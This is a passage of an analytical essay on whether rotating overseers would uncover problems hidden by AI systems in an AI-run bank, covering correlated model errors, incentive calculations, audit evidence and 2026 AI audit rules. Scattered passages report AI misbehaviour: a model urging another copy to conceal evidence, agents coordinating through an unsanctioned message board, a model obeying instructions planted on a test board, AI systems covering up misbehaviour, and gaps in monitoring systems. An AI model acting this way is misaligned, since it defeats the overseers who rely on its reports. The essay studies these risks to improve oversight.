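The threat to a loan officer also depended on a successor who could see what she had missed or hidden. If a bank replaces one copy of a model with another, the new copy has no personal history with the borrowers. But both copies had the same training, so the second will tend to misjudge borrowers in the same way, and its assessment is not an independent reading in Holmström's sense.

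Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

| Set of answers | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on 14,042 questions | 60 percent | 33 percent |
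| 349 models on 12,032 questions | 42 percent | 13 percent |

Suppose a bank looked for errors by comparing the old system's answers with the new one's. At the first set's rate, when both systems were wrong, their answers would differ in 40 percent of cases rather than 67 percent. The bank would have no warning in the rest. (This extension to banks is an inference from Kim and colleagues' figures.)

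Two models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or, in the larger set, shared a base architecture (their underlying design). A bank that accepts its supplier's upgrades will get a successor from the same company, whose errors are more likely to resemble those of the model it replaces. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. Switching suppliers is safer but doesn't fully solve the problem, because more accurate models made more similar errors even when their developers and designs differed.

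*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on most answers for that reason alone, so the paper's measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones had more mistakes in common, even when the comparison covered only models from different developers.

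In another test, nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One marker rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a larger model from another developer 67 percent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model got 41 percent right and the larger one 51 percent.

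Kim and colleagues partly explain how this happens. A model marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. A weaker successor could therefore overlook the incumbent's errors and report problems in loans the incumbent had rated correctly.

These results come from models now well behind the best ones, and from exam-style questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs, which is closer to judging a borrower, and the models' errors were again strongly related. Neither study looked at problems that a model had deliberately hidden, and two systems that make the same mistakes might still differ in what they disclose.

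The successor must also be willing to expose the incumbent. A new loan officer gained credit for finding a bad loan, but a new AI system has no such incentive unless its developer or the bank creates one. It might instead cooperate with the old system. Sol's attempts to get another copy to conceal evidence suggest this, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

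A successor that inherits the old system's notes could also inherit instructions in them. OpenAI tested something similar by giving models a browsing task and a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of samples. Astra followed them in none, although it interacted with the board in 27 percent. A bank would have reason to run such a test on any system it planned to use as a successor.

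### The people who answer for the system

The human managers who choose an AI system, set its instructions and sign its reports still have careers. A manager who knows that the AI has been rating weak borrowers too highly, and that a new manager will take over in the spring, is in much the same position as the Argentine loan officer. By inference from that study, rotating the managers could bring out what they know even if rotating the software achieves nothing.

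However, the manager can report only what she has noticed. If she reads only the AI's summaries, she may honestly believe that all is well. Knowing that a successor is coming might prompt her to check more carefully, which was one possible explanation for the better ratings in Argentina, but she would need time and some evidence to check.

For the threat of a successor to work, the person being replaced must also be the one who takes the blame. It was already unclear who that was when Indian farmers' loans passed from one officer to another. An AI system adds more people to blame, since a manager can point to the developer, the developer to the manager's instructions, and both to the previous version of the model. A bank would probably have to name one person who answers for the accuracy of the system's reports and hold her responsible even after she moves on.

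Developers also have reputations to protect. METR counted OpenAI's sharing of internal incidents in the company's favor. OpenAI published its figures on Sol's dishonesty after releasing a better model, when the comparison helped the new product. A developer has less reason to publish the failures of a model it is still trying to sell, so a bank might learn most about its current system from the tests published with the next one.

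## Would new reviewers find anything if they all read the same AI-produced records?

A bank could let AI systems approve its loans, keep its ledger and write its credit files, with a human manager to oversee them and sign their reports. If it replaced that manager every three years, each successor would read the same files. She could catch problems the last manager misread or excused, if the files still showed signs of them. She would probably also miss any problem that was never recorded, and a manager who knew this would have little reason to fear a successor's review.

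The two calculations below illustrate how much new reviewers' findings depend on the files. Both use made-up numbers because nobody seems to have measured how often AI-produced records contain signs of a concealed problem.

### How good must the successor's chances be?

In the earlier example of 2,000 loan officers, each successor had an even chance of finding a bad loan because she examined the borrower herself. A successor who works from files written by the system she is checking may have much worse odds. Let d be her chance of finding a problem that the incumbent has concealed. The other numbers are unchanged (p = 0.8 and q = 0.75), so 1,000 of the 2,000 loans are bad, and skilled officers made 200 of them.

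If every officer hides bad news, successors expose 1,000 × d of the bad loans. One in five of the exposed officers is skilled, so exposure cuts an officer's reputation to 0.20. The other 2,000 − 1,000d officers all look the same to the bank, and 1,000 − 200d of them are skilled. An officer who conceals a bad loan can therefore expect an average reputation of:

0.2d + (1 − d)(1 − 0.2d)/(2 − d)

This simplifies to (1 − 0.8d)/(2 − d). If she reports the loan, her reputation is 0.43 whatever the value of d.

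| Successor's chance of finding the problem (d) | Expected reputation if the officer conceals it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Conceal |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | Conceal |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | Conceal |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Conceal |
| 0.38 | 0.43 | About even |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Report |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | Report |

The threat works only when d is above about 0.38. The penalties at the Argentine bank implied a threshold between 22 and 43 percent, so 0.38 is at least plausible.

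The threshold is lower at a bank where officers already report honestly, because staying silent there looks worse once a successor finds the problem. By the same method, honest reporting survives until d falls to about 0.29. A bank that slowly handed its record-keeping to AI systems might therefore see its managers report honestly for years, then suddenly stop. To be sure of restoring honest reporting, the bank would have to raise d above 0.38 again.

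In an AI-run bank, the human manager takes the loan officer's place in this calculation. The comparison is imperfect because she may not have made any of the loans herself, but a bad loan still counts against her if she chose the system and signed its reports.

### Five readers of the same files

If a successor works only from the files, d is the chance that a problem left a sign in them multiplied by her chance of noticing it. If she notices half of the signs, about 77 percent of the concealed problems must have left one for her to find 38 percent of them.

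Suppose a bank appoints five managers in turn, and each notices 30 percent of the problems visible in the files. The chance that all five miss such a problem is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent, so together they catch 83 percent of the visible problems. But if only a fifth of the concealed problems left any sign in the files, the five managers catch 0.2 × 0.83, or 17 percent, of all concealed problems.

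With these numbers, no amount of rotation would deter an incumbent from concealing the problem, because more managers can't raise the total above 20 percent and concealment is still the better choice at d = 0.20.

The 83 percent figure also depends on the five managers reading independently. Suppose they all read a summary written by the same AI tool, and the tool leaves out the telling detail half the time. Because each omission affects all five managers, their combined chance of catching the detail falls from 17 to 8 percent. If each manager used a different tool and the tools failed in different cases, the chance would be 11 percent.

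It is hard to say whether one fifth is a reasonable guess. When several people write an organization's records, their mistakes and disagreements leave signs, such as a memo with the wrong date or an email that contradicts a report. A single AI system might unintentionally remove many of these signs. If it enters a wrong figure in the ledger and then drafts the credit memo from the ledger, the two documents will agree.

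On the other hand, software can log every step it takes, which loan officers don't do. An AI-run bank could leave far more evidence than an ordinary one, provided the AI systems can't change the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said developers should protect the tools that record what these systems do as critical security infrastructure.

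### What a newcomer can still add

The best argument for rotation is that a new manager can reread the files and also put new questions to the AI system that wrote them. The system's regular reports cover what earlier managers asked for, and Barak and colleagues warned that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask. Unlike a loan officer who has moved to another branch, the system is still available, and she can ask it about any loan with little effort.

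Outside AI testers make a similar case for themselves. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), their different perspective and specialized knowledge help them think of new ways to probe an AI system.

METR's work provides some evidence that new reviewers can find problems others have missed. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents after three weeks of testing. In March, a METR staff member had found several in parts of Anthropic's system, also in three weeks. The developers' own staff knew these systems better and had good reason to find the weaknesses first.

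However, the METR and Redwood testers attacked the monitoring systems directly instead of relying on the developers' reports. Their success is a good reason to bring in new people who can run their own tests, but it doesn't show that new people would find much by reading reports.

A newcomer can also check different transactions. Suppose 20 of 10,000 loan files contain a visible contradiction. A manager who checks 100 loans at random has an 18 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If her successor checks the same 100, the two learn nothing new, but if the successor checks a different 100, the chance that at least one of them picks a contradictory file rises to 33 percent. The bank could get the same benefit by having the first manager draw a new sample.

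Two other advantages are harder to get without replacing the reviewer. A newcomer hasn't already accepted the usual explanation for an oddity in the files. She also has less reason to defend the AI system, since she didn't choose it and hasn't signed its past reports.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

A new manager knows less about the business than the one she replaces, so she relies more on the files. She may accept as normal a report that a manager with ten years' experience might recognize as wrong. Any bank loses some expertise when it rotates managers, but the loss may be worse in an AI-run bank. Its first managers probably worked there before the AI systems arrived, and they remember which borrowers were reliable and how the figures used to look. Their successors will have learned the business from the AI systems' own records. After two or three rotations, the bank may have nobody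 left who learned about its customers any other way.

A new reviewer may also have far more records than one person can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that a six-person team METR placed inside Anthropic would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the company's internal documents. Krell had no part in the project, but AI systems can write reports much faster than people can read them, which supports his prediction.

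Outside evaluators often have even less to work with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' safety claims.

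A new reviewer also can't assume that the AI system will behave in the bank as it did in her tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, especially when several AI agents work together. An AI-run bank would be a complex system with several agents.

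### When reviewers use AI too

Bank supervisors have started using AI tools to handle some of their reading. The ECB's text-analysis tool, Athena, helps supervisors search and compare many documents. Another ECB tool, Heimdall, processes the questionnaires that banks submit about candidates for senior posts. GAO reported in 2025 that US financial regulators used AI for tasks such as spotting reporting errors and outliers. Officials told GAO that the output informed their staff's decisions but was never the only basis for them.

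Such tools can help a lot. If an examiner with an AI tool noticed 90 percent of the problems visible in the files instead of 30 percent, she would find 18 percent of all the concealed problems in the example above, slightly more than five examiners without the tool could find together. But even perfect reading could not raise the total above 20 percent, because the other concealed problems are not visible in the files.

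What a new examiner finds depends largely on whether her tool searches the records or summarizes them. A search tool takes her to the original passage, which she can read and judge for herself. If she reads a summary instead, the tool determines what she sees. When the bank's AI writes a credit file and the examiner's AI condenses it to a page, it is possible that nobody has read the file itself.

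Rotation does little to catch mistakes made by the software examiners use. An examiner who takes over a bank will usually use the same software as her predecessor, because her agency bought it for everyone. If it misjudges some kind of loan, each examiner in turn will get the same wrong assessment. The risk grows if the bank and its supervisor use similar models, since Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them. So a supervisory authority might gain more from switching the successor to different software than from the rotation itself. No one appears to have tested this with bank records.

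### Looking outside the records

A reviewer needs an outside source to find problems that left no sign in the files. An outside source can also make other problems easier to notice. For example, it takes little skill to see that a company's ledger shows $5 million in an account where its bank reports $1 million.

In the first calculation, if a successor caught half of the visible problems, the threat would work only if at least about 77 percent of concealed problems left a sign. If she caught 90 percent, because mismatches with outside records are easy to spot, the required share would fall to 43 percent.

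Auditors already use several such sources. The weaknesses described here are mostly inferences about how they would work in an AI-run organization.

A reviewer can ask a borrower, customer or supplier whether a debt or delivery is real. This check exposed Keystone and would probably have exposed Madoff. It fails if the organization chooses whom to ask or handles the reply, and it may also fail when AI runs the counterparty.

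Suppose a furniture maker's AI system orders 100 tons of timber from a supplier that is also run by AI. Only 60 tons arrive, but both systems copy the figure of 100 from the same electronic delivery note. When an auditor asks the supplier to confirm the delivery, its system checks its ledger and honestly reports 100 tons. The two records agree, but the auditor has only one piece of evidence because both came from the same note. To find the missing 40 tons, she needs evidence from another source, such as a reading from the scale at the factory gate.

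The two companies might also use the same AI model and misread an ambiguous contract in the same way. More worryingly, two AI systems that work together every day might learn to conceal each other's problems, as two loan officers might if they expected to inherit each other's borrowers. There is no evidence that this happens between companies, but METR has found AI agents coordinating in ways their developer had not approved.

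A company's bank is a good source for the company's balance because the bank owes the company that money. But a bank statement shows only that money moved, not why. Related companies can send the same money around in a circle and record each transfer as a sale. If the organization under review is a bank, the reviewer needs records from another institution, such as a central bank or a public credit registry like Argentina's.

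Tax returns are weaker evidence because the company files them itself, and its AI system may prepare them from the same false ledger. They are most useful when the company has reason to show different figures to lenders and the tax authority. A company that exaggerates its profits to lenders must either pay tax on the invented part or report a lower profit to the tax authority, in which case a reviewer who sees both documents can spot the difference.

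A physical inspection can establish that a warehouse, a crop or a borrower's shop exists. The reviewer should choose the places herself, because a list supplied by the AI system will leave out anything it has failed to record. She should check the ledger against the shelves to find recorded stock that doesn't exist, and the shelves against the ledger to find stock that nobody recorded. A visit can't show whether a borrower will repay, and it is no use for assets that exist only as data. Remote inspection through the organization's own cameras is little better than reading its records.

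New reviewers could interview employees, who may know things that never reached the files and may share doubts they would not write down. METR's proposed method for investigating AI incidents combines employee interviews with transcripts of what the AI did and a study of how it was trained, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

An AI-run organization has fewer people to interview, though, and they may know only what the system has told them. The most useful are probably those who still deal with outsiders, such as the person who answers customers' complaints. Employees may also be afraid to speak in front of a manager, and METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

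The organization can send a raw log of each AI action to an outside company as it happens, so the AI system can't rewrite it later. These logs would be the best evidence of what the system did and in what order. They would be incomplete if the system could act without triggering the log, and METR's and Redwood's tests suggest that monitoring systems have some gaps. The logs also cover only the system's side of events, so they can show that the AI approved a loan after reading a document but not that the document was forged. A large organization's logs would be too long for anyone to read without another AI tool.

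Of these sources, only staff interviews are much use for soft information, such as whether a borrower's managers are honest. Even interviews won't help if nobody at an AI-run bank has formed an opinion about whether they are. Somebody would then have to meet the managers to get an independent view of the borrower.

### Do the new AI rules require rotation or access?

Several arrangements for auditing AI appeared in 2026. Most apply to the companies that develop AI models, not to organizations that use them, so an AI-run bank would still answer mainly to bank examiners. But the arrangements show what lawmakers and developers currently expect of someone who oversees AI.

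| Arrangement | Must the reviewer change? | Evidence the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No limit on reappointing the same auditor | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, under the developer's security rules |
| California AB 1405 | No | No right of access, but the auditor must disclose gaps |
| California SB 813 | No | No right of access |
| White House accord | No | Not specified |
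| Anthropic's agreement with METR | No time limit reported | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's pilot assessments | Projects end after weeks or months, with no scheduled successor reported | Materials agreed for each project |

Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, signed in July, which is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Starting in 2028, it will apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the most computationally demanding models. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

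The audit provisions in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, set no limit on how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. Each report must name the people who worked on the audit and describe the information they reviewed, so a reader could at least see whether the same people review the same information each year.

The auditor has broad access, but to protect its secrets the developer can stop her from taking notes or keeping copies, and can require her to read documents on its premises. She may therefore have little to hand over to a successor, much as OCC examiners left no drafts behind. State officials see even less. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to unredacted audit reports. If the state rotated its own officials, each would read the same redacted copy.

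Rotation might be difficult in Illinois even if the law required it. Latham & Watkins expects the rules on competence and independence to leave few qualified auditors at first, because traditional auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. If only two or three firms qualified, a developer would soon run out of new ones.

California's AB 1405, passed in September, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can carry out audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate systems they helped to build or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months. These rules cover ties that exist when the audit starts, but not the closeness that can develop over many years of auditing the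 same client.

AB 1405 is more useful for what it would leave the next auditor. The auditor must report anything within the scope of the audit that she did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access she had. She must also keep the documents that support her results for at least ten years. A new auditor who read the previous report would know what had not been examined, which the FDIC's reports did not always show. But AB 1405 does not require the previous auditor to share her supporting documents with the new one.

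SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The criteria cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. Under the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer or user of AI has to hire one of these organizations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

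The White House accord that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not mention rotation or what evidence the outside auditor can demand.

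The accord's outside auditor is supposed to check whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. The quoted text would allow the auditor to do this either by testing them or by reading the internal team's reports that they work.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The AI industry's closest equivalent to a bank's resident examiners is the "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside an AI developer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would use them.

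On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as exceptions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require certain narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

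This is much better than reading a finished report, because METR can look for the raw evidence behind Anthropic's claims. Before the agreement, METR had relied more on what the company chose to provide. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included passages redacted from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, all of which came from Anthropic.

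According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, and it encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But the published accounts mention no limit on how long the six can stay. They will share an office with the people they assess and depend on those people's goodwill, a situation that the five-year rules for bank examiners are meant to cut short.

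The company also chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. The two already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Rotating evaluators would not help if the company could replace one commercial partner with another.

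OpenAI's version is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that the company signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, Transluce has a project of about six weeks, METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. The post argues that this falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. It quotes three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, who object that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but the limits they criticize are in the published terms.

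One of those limits is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from interviewing staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's remark could still show Apollo where to look.

The short projects bring in new people, but they aren't rotation, because each team studies a different question and no team rechecks what an earlier one might have missed. A short deadline can also help a company hide something, as it helped Keystone, because the company only has to delay its answers until the evaluators leave.

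A few organizations do much of this work, often reviewing the same companies again. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Seeing several companies lets METR notice when one of them is unusual, as the Federal Reserve's specialist teams can with banks. But if METR has a blind spot, it may miss the same problem at four of the largest developers.

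No published study appears to have tested rotating the people who oversee AI systems, either by comparing new overseers with established ones or by checking whether current overseers report more before a handover. METR's repeated reviews can't show whether rotation helps, because no second evaluator has reviewed the same reports with the same access.
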